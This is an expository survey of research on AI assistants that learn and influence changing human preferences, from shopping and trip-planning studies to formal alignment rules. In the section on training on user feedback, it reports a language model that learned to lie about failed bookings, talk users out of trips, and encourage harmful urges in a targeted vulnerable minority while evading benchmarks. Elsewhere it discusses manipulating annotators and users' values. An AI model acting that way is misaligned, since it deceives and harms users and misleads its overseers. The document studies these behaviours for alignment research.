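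In interviews, several participants said their definition of respect had changed as they saw new examples or considered the system's suggestions. Others kept the same rules throughout. These changes complicate the comparison between the versions of the system with and without dialogue. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies, explains that the version without dialogue used only what people had written before reflecting. The researchers tested both versions on judgements people made afterwards, so if someone's definition changed in between, the version without dialogue was using an outdated one. The dialogue also gave the other version more information. The results show that dialogue helped the system match people's later judgements, but not whether it uncovered a view they already held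 or gave them a new one.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) focuses on people who don't know enough to answer an assistant's questions. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a price limit when asked, but they may need to see some boots before they know which style they like, and may need an explanation before they can say how deep the tread should be.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, the study counted any written answer as a preference, so some people may have made one up on the spot. It also didn't check whether people would give the same answer later.

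The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which AI shopping assistants talk to simulated customers for up to five turns and recommend five items. Each customer picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The assistant succeeds if the chosen item is the one that a real person bought or rated highly in the original data.

None of the five language models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three product areas (clothes, films and books). Helping customers form preferences was harder than finding the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received a full list of preferences, but 27.6% when it had to help the customer form them. All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do now.

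When the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A planning app could likewise mention crowds, shade and walking distance even if the traveller hasn't asked about them.

CoShop still assumes a fixed goal, in that the right item is settled before the conversation begins and a simulated customer never revises or forgets a preference. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may do both. The simulated customers discover preferences the test has already assigned them, so CoShop can't show how an assistant should treat someone who changes their mind.

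### Is a fixed goal good enough for short tasks?

Changes in goals may matter little if the traveller answers 25 questions in ten minutes, since there is little time for drift. Suppose someone answers 40 questions about two options they find nearly equal, and their utility difference drifts steadily by 0.5, enough to move their chance of choosing one option from 44% to 56%. Using all the answers to estimate what they want at the end gives a typical error of about 0.40. Dropping the older half raises it to 0.46, because the loss of data outweighs the benefit of using more recent answers. But if the difference drifts by 2, which moves the chance from 27% to 73%, the typical error is 1.05 with all the answers and 0.67 with the newer half.

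Goals can change even in a short session. Designer 3 adopted his new goal within half an hour, and the conversations about respect took 16 minutes on average. But both tasks encouraged people to rethink, because the designers had an open brief and the reflective dialogue suggested new criteria. Assuming a fixed goal is probably more accurate when someone is adjusting four sliders to meet a target than when they are deciding what to make.

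To test directly whether a person's goal changes, a developer could ask 40 questions in random order, then repeat ten of the early ones at the end. Some answers would change by chance. For example, a person who chooses A 90% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of repeats. The developer could measure this background rate by repeating other questions after about a minute, although people may remember their last answer. If reversals were no more common after half an hour than after a minute, the developer could reasonably use a fixed goal for that task. If they were more common and mostly favoured the same features, such as quieter trips, the person's goal or knowledge would probably have changed.

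The developer could then ask people which of their two answers they stand by and why, and give some people full information at the start to see how many reversals this prevents. The developer could also fit both a fixed and a changing utility function to the same sessions, use each to recommend a trip, and ask travellers afterwards whether they were glad they went.

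## What if the system changes what the person wants?

A traveller's goal can change on its own, but the planning app's suggestions can also change it. Suppose the company trains the app to earn high ratings for its trips. The traveller loves remote coastal walks, but the app is bad at finding them, so these trips earn 5 out of 10. Coach tours are much easier to book. The traveller would rate one only 3 today, but after three tours and some messages promoting coach travel, the traveller would come to like them and rate them 8.

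Over n trips, the walks earn 5n points. The coach tours earn

3 × 3 + 8 × (n − 3) = 8n − 15

The tours are behind at first, level at the fifth trip and ahead from the sixth. Over ten trips they earn 65 points against 50 for the walks, although the app hasn't become any better at finding what the traveller originally wanted.

A system can learn to change what the traveller wants without anyone intending it. Training makes actions more likely if they led to high scores, and changing the traveller's taste can raise the score just as making a better suggestion can.

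### Two sets of values, two verdicts

Engineers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

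- a set of states s, such as the trips the traveller has taken so far
- a set of actions a, such as suggesting a walk or a tour
- a set of reward parameters θ, each representing a state of mind the person could be in
- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind, which scores every step from that point of view
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind.

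The system can influence the person because the transition function lets its action affect θ′, the person's next state of mind. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people can't reliably separate the three.

The definition leaves open which reward function should score a step. To see why this matters, reduce the traveller's story to one decision.

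| | Score by present values | Score by the values the traveller would come to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the traveller alone | 5 | Not given |
| Influence the traveller | 3 | 8 |

Leaving the traveller alone scores 5 by their initial values, while influencing them scores 3. Judging by final values reverses the ranking. If the app leaves the traveller alone, their final values are the same as their initial ones, so the score is still 5. If it influences them, the score by their final values is 8. Both rankings rest on the same correct forecast, so learning more about the traveller's tastes wouldn't show which option is better.

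Comparing 8 with 5 is less reliable than it looks, because the two scores come from different states of mind. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so we can't use them to put the two sets of values on a common scale. Ratings and clicks provide absolute numbers, but someone who gives higher ratings isn't necessarily better off.

The missing score also matters because the influenced traveller might give being left alone a 10. Both versions of the traveller would then rather be left alone, but influence would still score higher, by 8 to 5. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which doing nothing scores 5 before the person is influenced and 25 afterwards, while influence scores 0 before and 20 afterwards. The person prefers doing nothing by five points both before and after. But a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at the time, then adds up the scores,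 gets the highest total by influencing the person at every step except the last.

### Eight ways to decide whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, each with a different rule for choosing which values to use when scoring the system's actions. They tested the rules on small invented cases, two of which show most of the differences.

In one example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. He scores each step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy content. Seeing the content turns him into a believer, who scores each step at 100 if the AI shows him more of it and −100 if it doesn't. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would be miserable as one. The AI can motivate him to become a poet or leave him alone.

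| Rule | Values that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held by then without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
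| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Present values, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the developer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to hold | Leave alone | Leave alone |

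A system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to influence a person whenever there is enough time for the later gains to outweigh the initial loss. Bob's first exposure loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so over three steps influencing him scores 100 and inaction scores 30. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where the person has two possible sets of values, the system's actions have predictable effects and the change is irreversible. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person's values.

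Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because Bob's initial objections don't count. Influencing him is the best policy even if the AI acts only once.

Initial reward prevents a change in someone's values from changing the scores, but it still leads the AI to push Derek into a life he will hate, because his initial values favour poetry. It can also reward a system for preventing people's values from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whatever task they do. One player starts out caring only about serving dishes, but could easily carry an onion to a pot on the way back across the kitchen. Doing so would lead them to enjoy working with onions, so a robot that maximises their initial reward does best by blocking their way. Asking the person again later may not help, because someone whose values the system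 has locked in may say they want to stay as they are.

The natural shifts reward lets people develop as they would have on their own, but does not help them develop further. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would keep his ambition if left alone.

Myopic reward rules out manipulation that takes several steps to work, but it also hides delayed harms. For example, clickbait attracts clicks but eventually loses readers' trust, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. A system can also plan further ahead than its developer realises. Suppose a video site always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, then retrains the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning the whole session.

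The privileged-reward approach works only as well as the developer's choice of reward. Carroll and colleagues count the doughnut experiments by Evans and colleagues, which treat temptation as a bias, as an example of this approach.

### When caution means doing nothing

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone. ParetoUD requires "unambiguous desirability" (UD), which means that every set of values the person could come to hold must rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. This rules out influencing the traveller, because their present values score it at 3 and inaction at 5. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be made better according to one set of values without becoming worse according to another.

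ParetoUD allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare in the paper's examples, and inaction is often the only policy that qualifies. The constrained rule is at least as restrictive, since it forbids any change in how the person's values develop, even one that every version of the person would welcome.

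Diana's case shows a drawback of this caution. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she would want the nudges, even at times when she is tired. Under both cautious rules, the trainer would leave her on the sofa, though many people would think a nudge was fine.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. Diana scores a nudge at −100 when tired and 100 when energised, and a nudge changes her state of mind just as conspiracy content changes Bob's. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't both encourage Diana and protect Bob. A more detailed description might separate them, such as one recording that conspiracy theories are false. But somebody would have to decide that truth is relevant, and decide what is relevant for every other kind of influence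 the system might have.

### Which rules do existing methods follow?

Developers rarely choose one of these rules explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that developers' training methods come close to particular rules. For example, using reinforcement learning to train a recommender to maximise total clicks is close to the real-time reward rule, because people click on what they want at that moment.

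Standard RLHF resembles final reward because an annotator judges a response after reading it, so the response can get a higher rating by persuading the annotator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes how authoritative language could fool annotators into approving incorrect outputs. RLHF also partly resembles myopic reward, since annotators usually judge one response at a time. If a developer learned a user's reward function once and then trained a chatbot to maximise it over long conversations, the method would resemble initial reward.

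These comparisons are loose because they assume that the system can infer people's states of mind from what it observes, that everyone's mind changes in the same way, and that training covers every relevant situation. In most RLHF, the annotator isn't the person the chatbot later talks to, so the chatbot has an incentive to sway the annotator. When the assumptions fail, the system learns a mixture of different people's values at different times, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect that mixture to be safer.

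Their analysis also identifies the best policy under each rule, which training may never find.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model trained with a simple method would learn harmful ways to win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it on the conversations these users liked most and least, then repeated the process until approval stopped rising. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns, but the four settings together had about 128,000 different starting points.

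| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Lie about the booking, or steer the user away from it |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

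The booking setting is the most similar to the planning app. The model's booking tool returned an error, which users couldn't see and didn't like hearing about. Besides lying, the model learned to cast doubt on the trip, since someone who no longer wants to go won't complain about a failed booking. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder for users to detect than the lie, which they would eventually have discovered. In other settings, filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no single filter worked best in every setting.

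In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. When only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the other users appropriate advice. The background information described these 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed such direct descriptions.

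Harmful behaviour is hard to detect in average scores when the model targets only a small group of users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding standard safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples.

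The original model had behaved well in almost all of the settings, so the training must have produced or greatly strengthened these tactics. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. However, Williams and colleagues had written the simulated users so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users might still reward such behaviour, and the 2% result suggests that such a minority is enough. Thumbs-up ratings from real users may also have contributed to the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

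Much of this behaviour wins approval without changing what anyone wants. A user who is told that their political views are right may hold the same views afterwards. In the booking and advice settings, the model did change what users decided to do, but a decision made within two turns is not a lasting change in taste. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't make harmful behaviour significantly more common. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a system would learn to make someone like coach tours over several weeks.

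### Changes in real people

Experiments have measured how social media changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one with 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people randomly chosen to lose access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

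Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if the person's values develop differently from how they would have developed without it. The second experiment comes close to measuring this directly. But removing Facebook also removes friends' posts, so the result can't show how much the ranking algorithm contributed. Emotions and political attitudes are also only indirect evidence of a change in preferences. And in both experiments researchers chose the intervention, so neither shows that an algorithm had learned to influence people because doing so helped it meet its objective.

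### Present wishes or later ones?

Even a perfect measurement of influence wouldn't show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

One position is that the assistant should respect the preferences people had before it influenced them. This protects Bob, and it lets Alice bind herself to a plan. But if Alice has recovered, or has thought it over and decided that the diet isn't worth it, the assistant would be enforcing a preference she no longer has.

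A defender could reply that people's present preferences include preferences about how they change. Alice could say when her instruction should lapse, and a traveller could ask the app to help them learn to enjoy museums. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people sometimes set out to change their own values, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. This reply answers the objection only for changes that people can foresee and think to ask for.

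The opposite position is that later preferences should count for more, because people are often better able to judge an experience once they have had it. Diana is a plausible example. But a system can create the approval it later receives. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied.

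The usual reply is to count later preferences only if they are better informed. Alice's wouldn't qualify if the assistant had misled her about the risks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this reply for cases where people change their minds because they have learned something or thought harder. They argue that it fails when values drift, when people deliberately change their values, or when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. For example, someone who gradually comes to prefer coach tours to walks may be no better informed about either than before.

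### Judging how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose judging the process by which preferences change. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, as in education, and they criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. In their approach, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system shouldn't set someone's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against each other.
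- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back, the person should stand by what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The system should shift preferences only so far, and only so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

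Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, because a person the system has manipulated may endorse the result. The other constraints are meant to prevent this. If the app misled the traveller about how crowded the coastal paths were, it would violate epistemic integrity even if the traveller ended up happy.

Bounded influence is the most precisely defined of the five. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must satisfy

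Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a total budget for influence. This formula doesn't quite do what Kanwal and Tran want. Suppose the app reduces the weight the traveller gives to quiet by 0.05 in the first week and has no further effect. The gap remains 0.05 every week, so a budget of 0.5 runs out after ten weeks, although nothing has changed since the first. Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on speed, but it limits the size of the gap. It permits a sudden jump of size δ and forbids a slow change that goes further. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one step to the next would come closer to their aim.

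A deeper objection is that somebody still has to choose the baseline, the budget and the standard of accuracy, and those choices determine which influence counts as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave them open. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system works badly when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They reply that every system that influences people already involves such choices, and that writing them down lets others examine and dispute them. They suggest matching the baseline to the setting, for example by comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, and setting stricter requirements for systems that have more influence. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but they report no experiments, so we don't know whether anyone could measure the quantities it needs.

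### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than to satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. In their view, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps people make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It lets their values grow without manipulating them, and it refuses to help them harm others.

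The assistant would still need to learn what each user prefers, but would use this as information about how to help. The planning app would still learn that the traveller likes quiet places, but raising the traveller's ratings by changing their taste would no longer count as a success.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it. On this view, their answers are evidence about a standard and should not be described as their own preferences.

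Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the objection that "a good assistant" is too vague to build. They argue that developers can now train language models on people's judgements of good assistance, or on written principles, as in constitutional AI. Developers can then use the ideal without defining it completely, but whoever makes the judgements or writes the principles must still settle the hard question of when influence becomes manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, since people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values should count.

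Training on such judgements also creates an incentive to impress the judges. Williams and colleagues think this incentive is weaker when the judges are outside annotators, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it and so can't exploit that person's weaknesses. It could still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But an outside judge who could see the app's failed searches would be harder to fool than a traveller who sees only a friendly suggestion to take the coach.

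## Can an assistant infer goals and biases and leave the designer in charge?

Letting a system only give advice limits what it can do to a person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) turns this idea into a method called AI-advised decision-making. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has no record of what this person wanted in earlier problems. It has to infer both the person's goal and their biases from how they respond to its suggestions, while the person keeps making the decisions.

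### A suggestion, a response and an update

Suppose the traveller is building an itinerary on the screen by adding and removing sights. Each round has four steps:

1. The assistant suggests one change, such as adding a garden.
2. The traveller thinks of a change of their own, compares it with the suggestion, and makes one of the two changes or neither.
3. The assistant works out how likely different kinds of people would have been to do the same, and updates its beliefs about the traveller by Bayes' rule.
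4. The assistant plans its next suggestion.

The third step requires a user model. De Peuter and Kaski assume that the first change the person thinks of is a with probability

P(first idea is a) = p(a)e^(β₁Q(a)) / (sum of p(b)e^(β₁Q(b)) over all available changes b)

Here Q(a) is the change's long-run value, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and p(a) allows some ideas to come to mind more easily than others. The person then switches from their own idea a to the suggestion a′ with probability

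P(switch from a to a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₂(Q(a′) − Q(a))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. It has its own rationality parameter, β₂, because judging a suggestion is easier than thinking of one. The model represents biases through Q, which measures value as the person sees it. If the person misjudges distances or never considers some of the options, the model calculates Q using the misjudged distances or only the options the person considered.

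Suppose the assistant assigns a 50% chance that the traveller likes gardens. It suggests one that is two kilometres from the current route, and the traveller says no. People who like gardens accept such suggestions 80% of the time, and other people accept them 20% of the time. If the assistant ignores bias, its estimate that the traveller likes gardens falls to 20%. If it instead allows a 50% chance that the traveller is anchored to the current route and refuses anything far from it, the estimate for gardens falls only to 40%, while the estimate for anchoring rises to 67%.

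Both assistants then suggest a garden beside the route, and the traveller accepts. The first assistant is back at 50% confidence that the traveller likes gardens. The second is 73% confident that the traveller likes gardens and 76% confident that the traveller is anchored.

The second assistant does better only if refusing a distant garden is a bias. A traveller with a sore knee might refuse it for a good reason. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell a bias from a good reason from behaviour without assumptions about what people want. Here the developer supplies those assumptions by deciding which explanations the assistant considers.

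To choose a suggestion, the assistant first samples a possible goal and set of biases from its current beliefs about the person. It then simulates how someone with that goal and those biases would respond to a suggestion, and scores the result by that goal. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, concentrating on suggestions that have scored well so far, and picks the one with the highest average score. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves.

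The planner also accounts for what it would learn from the person's response. After a simulated rejection, it plans the next step mainly for the kinds of people who would have rejected the suggestion. It may therefore choose a suggestion that helps distinguish anchored people from others, even when everyone would accept a slightly better one.

### Planning a day trip

De Peuter and Kaski tested the method on simulated people who planned a day trip of up to 12 hours, choosing from 100 sights. Each sight had a location, a visiting time, an admission cost and some of 20 topics. A trip scored well if the person spent a lot of the day at sights that matched their interests and the total cost was acceptable to them. The software generated the sights at random, although Aalto University described the task as planning a day in Paris.

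About half of the simulated people were anchored, so they never considered adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The researchers ran the test 75 times, with new people and sights each time, and compared advice with four alternatives:

- The person planned without help.
- The assistant watched the person plan for a while, inferred their goal and biases, and then planned the trip itself.
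- The assistant asked the person to compare pairs of complete trips, then planned the trip itself.
- The assistant planned by default but could hand a decision back to the person when it was unsure.

People with advice had significantly better trips than people in any of these groups from 18 interactions onwards. An interaction was either a change the person made or a question they answered. The advantage took time to appear because every trip started empty and people with advice had to make each change themselves, while the automated methods could fill in the itinerary. When the assistant could make changes as well as suggest them, it outperformed all four alternatives from eight interactions onwards. De Peuter estimates that assistance saved about a third of the designer's effort in this task.

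The advising assistant learned people's goals slightly more accurately, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to account for its better results. They think advice did well mainly because people ignored most of the bad suggestions, whereas an automated planner's mistakes went straight into the trip.

This explanation depends on a generous assumption about people's judgement. The researchers set β₂ to ten times β₁, which made the simulated people much better at judging suggestions than at coming up with ideas. By the paper's formulas, a half-hour visit that fully matches someone's interests adds about 0.04 to the value of a cheap trip. With β₁ at 2.5, the middle of its range, a person would be only about 1.1 times as likely to think of that sight as of a worthless one, if both were otherwise equally easy to think of. But if the person had the worthless sight in mind and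 the assistant suggested the good one, they would switch 74% of the time. Most people probably do find it easier to judge ideas than to invent them, but the researchers chose the factor of ten without measuring it.

To find out whether inferring the bias helped, De Peuter and Kaski also tested an assistant that assumed nobody was anchored and another that assumed everybody was. The assistant that inferred anchoring did significantly better than both after 11 interactions. It identified who was anchored with 95% accuracy after two interactions, but this made little difference at first because there were still good sights nearby.

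### Managing an inventory

In the second test, simulated people decided how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. They lost money by storing unsold stock and also by running out, like a bakery whose customers go elsewhere when there are no croissants left. Demand was uncertain, but each person planned as if it would equal a single figure:

planned demand = average demand + θ × standard deviation of demand

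An optimist has a positive θ and tends to make too much, while a pessimist has a negative θ and tends to make too little. The researchers ran this test 20 times.

| Who made the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Person without help | 123.7 |
| Assistant, with the option of handing decisions back | 163.1 |
| Person for ten periods, then the assistant | 165.6 |
| Person with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
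| Person with advice from an assistant that assumed pessimism | 173.3 |
| Person with advice from an assistant that assumed no bias | 175.5 |
| Person with advice from an assistant that assumed optimism | 179.9 |
| Person with advice from an assistant that inferred the bias | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knew the true reward function | 187.6 |

With advice, people did almost as well as an automated system that knew exactly what they wanted. Advice also worked better than letting the assistant act directly, perhaps because mistakes in managing stock are hard to undo and nobody checked the assistant's actions.

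Inferring the bias was significantly better than assuming one, but accounted for only a small part of the gain. Advice raised the reward by 61.8, and the three assistants that assumed a fixed bias achieved between 80% and 91% of that. An assistant's advice might therefore help people a lot even if its developer couldn't model biases well.

Advice alone also required the most work, since the person made all 50 decisions. For people who wanted to make very few decisions, the best option was an automated system that guessed their goal without observing them. Combining advice with automation did best from 19 interactions to the end of the test.

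### What the simulated people couldn't do

The simulated people behaved according to the same model the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when this model is wrong, and that nobody is likely to build a perfect model of a human. The assistant had to infer whether someone was anchored, but its model already specified that anchoring meant a limit of exactly 500 metres. Real travellers might have a vaguer limit, or a bias that isn't on the assistant's list.

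The method also assumes that a person's goal and way of deciding stay fixed. A simulated optimist who runs a bakery for 50 periods never notices the unsold croissants, and a simulated traveller never loses patience with bad suggestions or discovers a new interest. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* argues that keeping designers active suits the way they develop their idea of the goal, through trial and error. Advice leaves them free to change direction, but this assistant would misinterpret the change, as would any learner that assumes a fixed goal. The method therefore doesn't answer the criticism about changing goals.

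It goes further towards answering the criticism about control, because the traveller can add any sight on the list at any time, whereas in basic preferential Bayesian optimisation they could only choose between two options. But the developer still decides what is on the list, and the simulations couldn't measure whether people would feel more in charge than the designers in the virtual-reality experiment did.

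Kaski's group later relaxed one of these assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts sensibly on unreliable memories, such as someone who looks for their phone in the wrong rooms. The person's beliefs can change as they forget, but the strength of their memory stays the same. In a simulated maze, the assistant worked out how forgetful a person was from fewer than 100 steps. It could then learn when a reminder would be enough and when the person needed to be told what to do. A reminder leaves more of the decision to the person. However, the people in this study were also simulated with the assistant's own model.

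### How good advice can leave people worse off

An assistant can do harm even if it knows the goal perfectly and always recommends the best action. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a simple example, retold here as a day trip. A traveller can visit a museum, worth 0.5, or go on a mountain walk. The walk has a fork, with one path leading to a superb view worth 1 and the other to a miserable afternoon worth −1. Without help, the traveller always chooses the museum. If they reached the fork, they would pick a path at random.

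The best plan is to take the walk and then the right path, so a naive assistant recommends both. Suppose the traveller follows each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At the fork, they take the right path with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which makes the walk worth α on average. The day as a whole is worth

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α

This is better than 0.5 only if α is more than a half. A traveller who follows a quarter of the recommendations gets 0.44 on average and would have been better off without the assistant. They start the walk because of the advice but often don't get past the fork.

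Even rare departures from advice can be disastrous if the stakes are high enough. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. In the example above, if the wrong path led off a cliff and carried a penalty of 1,000 instead of 1, a traveller who followed 99% of the recommendations would average about −4. People also reject advice far more often than this traveller does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time.

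The remedy is for the assistant to plan for what the person will do instead of what they should do. For a traveller who rarely listens, the assistant should recommend the museum. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the assistant knows how the person behaves and how often they accept advice, its best suggestions under this approach never leave the person worse off, on average, than having no help. If it doesn't know these things, it can learn both during the task using Bayes' rule.

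They tested this on simulated people crossing a grid where some squares attracted or repelled them. When people accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the learning assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move, and as well as one that knew the person's behaviour in advance. The most damaging error was to greatly overestimate how often people would listen. In another test, where people became less receptive over time and the assistant could stay silent, it learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

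Dieckow and Murena's assistant knows the task's reward from the start and uses the person's attractions and aversions to explain why they depart from the best route. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant has to learn the reward, which is the harder problem for a planning app. It predicts whether the person will accept each suggestion, so it should avoid the mountain walk if its user model is right. If the model overestimates people's willingness to listen, the assistant could make the same mistake as the naive one.

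### Suggestions that are hard to judge

People may also reject a good suggestion because checking it takes too much effort. A traveller can easily judge one extra stop but may dismiss a completely new itinerary without reading it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this effort to the choice model:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(gain in value − ρ × g(distance))))

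Distance is how far the proposal is from the current design, g converts it into effort, ρ is how strongly that effort deters the person, and κ plays the role of β.

The proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the person will probably reject. In the paper's example, the gain in value equals the distance, effort grows with the square of the distance, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where they accept about 18% of the time. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted will therefore miss useful evidence.

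In a simulated task where distant proposals were hard to judge, a planner that took this difficulty into account got simulated users to their preferred goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the best method that looked only one step ahead. When distant proposals were easier to judge, the planner had no advantage. A real designer might resent spending time on suggestions that the assistant expects them to reject, but the simulated users had no way to object.

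### A test with human players

The best evidence from real people comes from an assistant that acts alongside its user. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The person had to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant could place and break blocks, but it didn't know which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person was supposed to build.

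AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, as De Peuter and Kaski's assistant does. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

The researchers also tried training the assistant only on the reward from its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. An assistant that shares the person's reward gains nothing by taking over a task that the person would do equally well.

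To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated players, so they compared eight models of how people build. Models that only pursued the goal predicted real players' actions poorly and built too fast. One of these, which approximated the Boltzmann rationality common in inverse reinforcement learning, finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models that only imitated people predicted single actions more accurately but finished at most 41%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning and finished 75%. This result is a reason to check De Peuter and Kaski's user model against real behaviour, because it also relies on a Boltzmann formula, although it adds biases.

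Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice build, in random order, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

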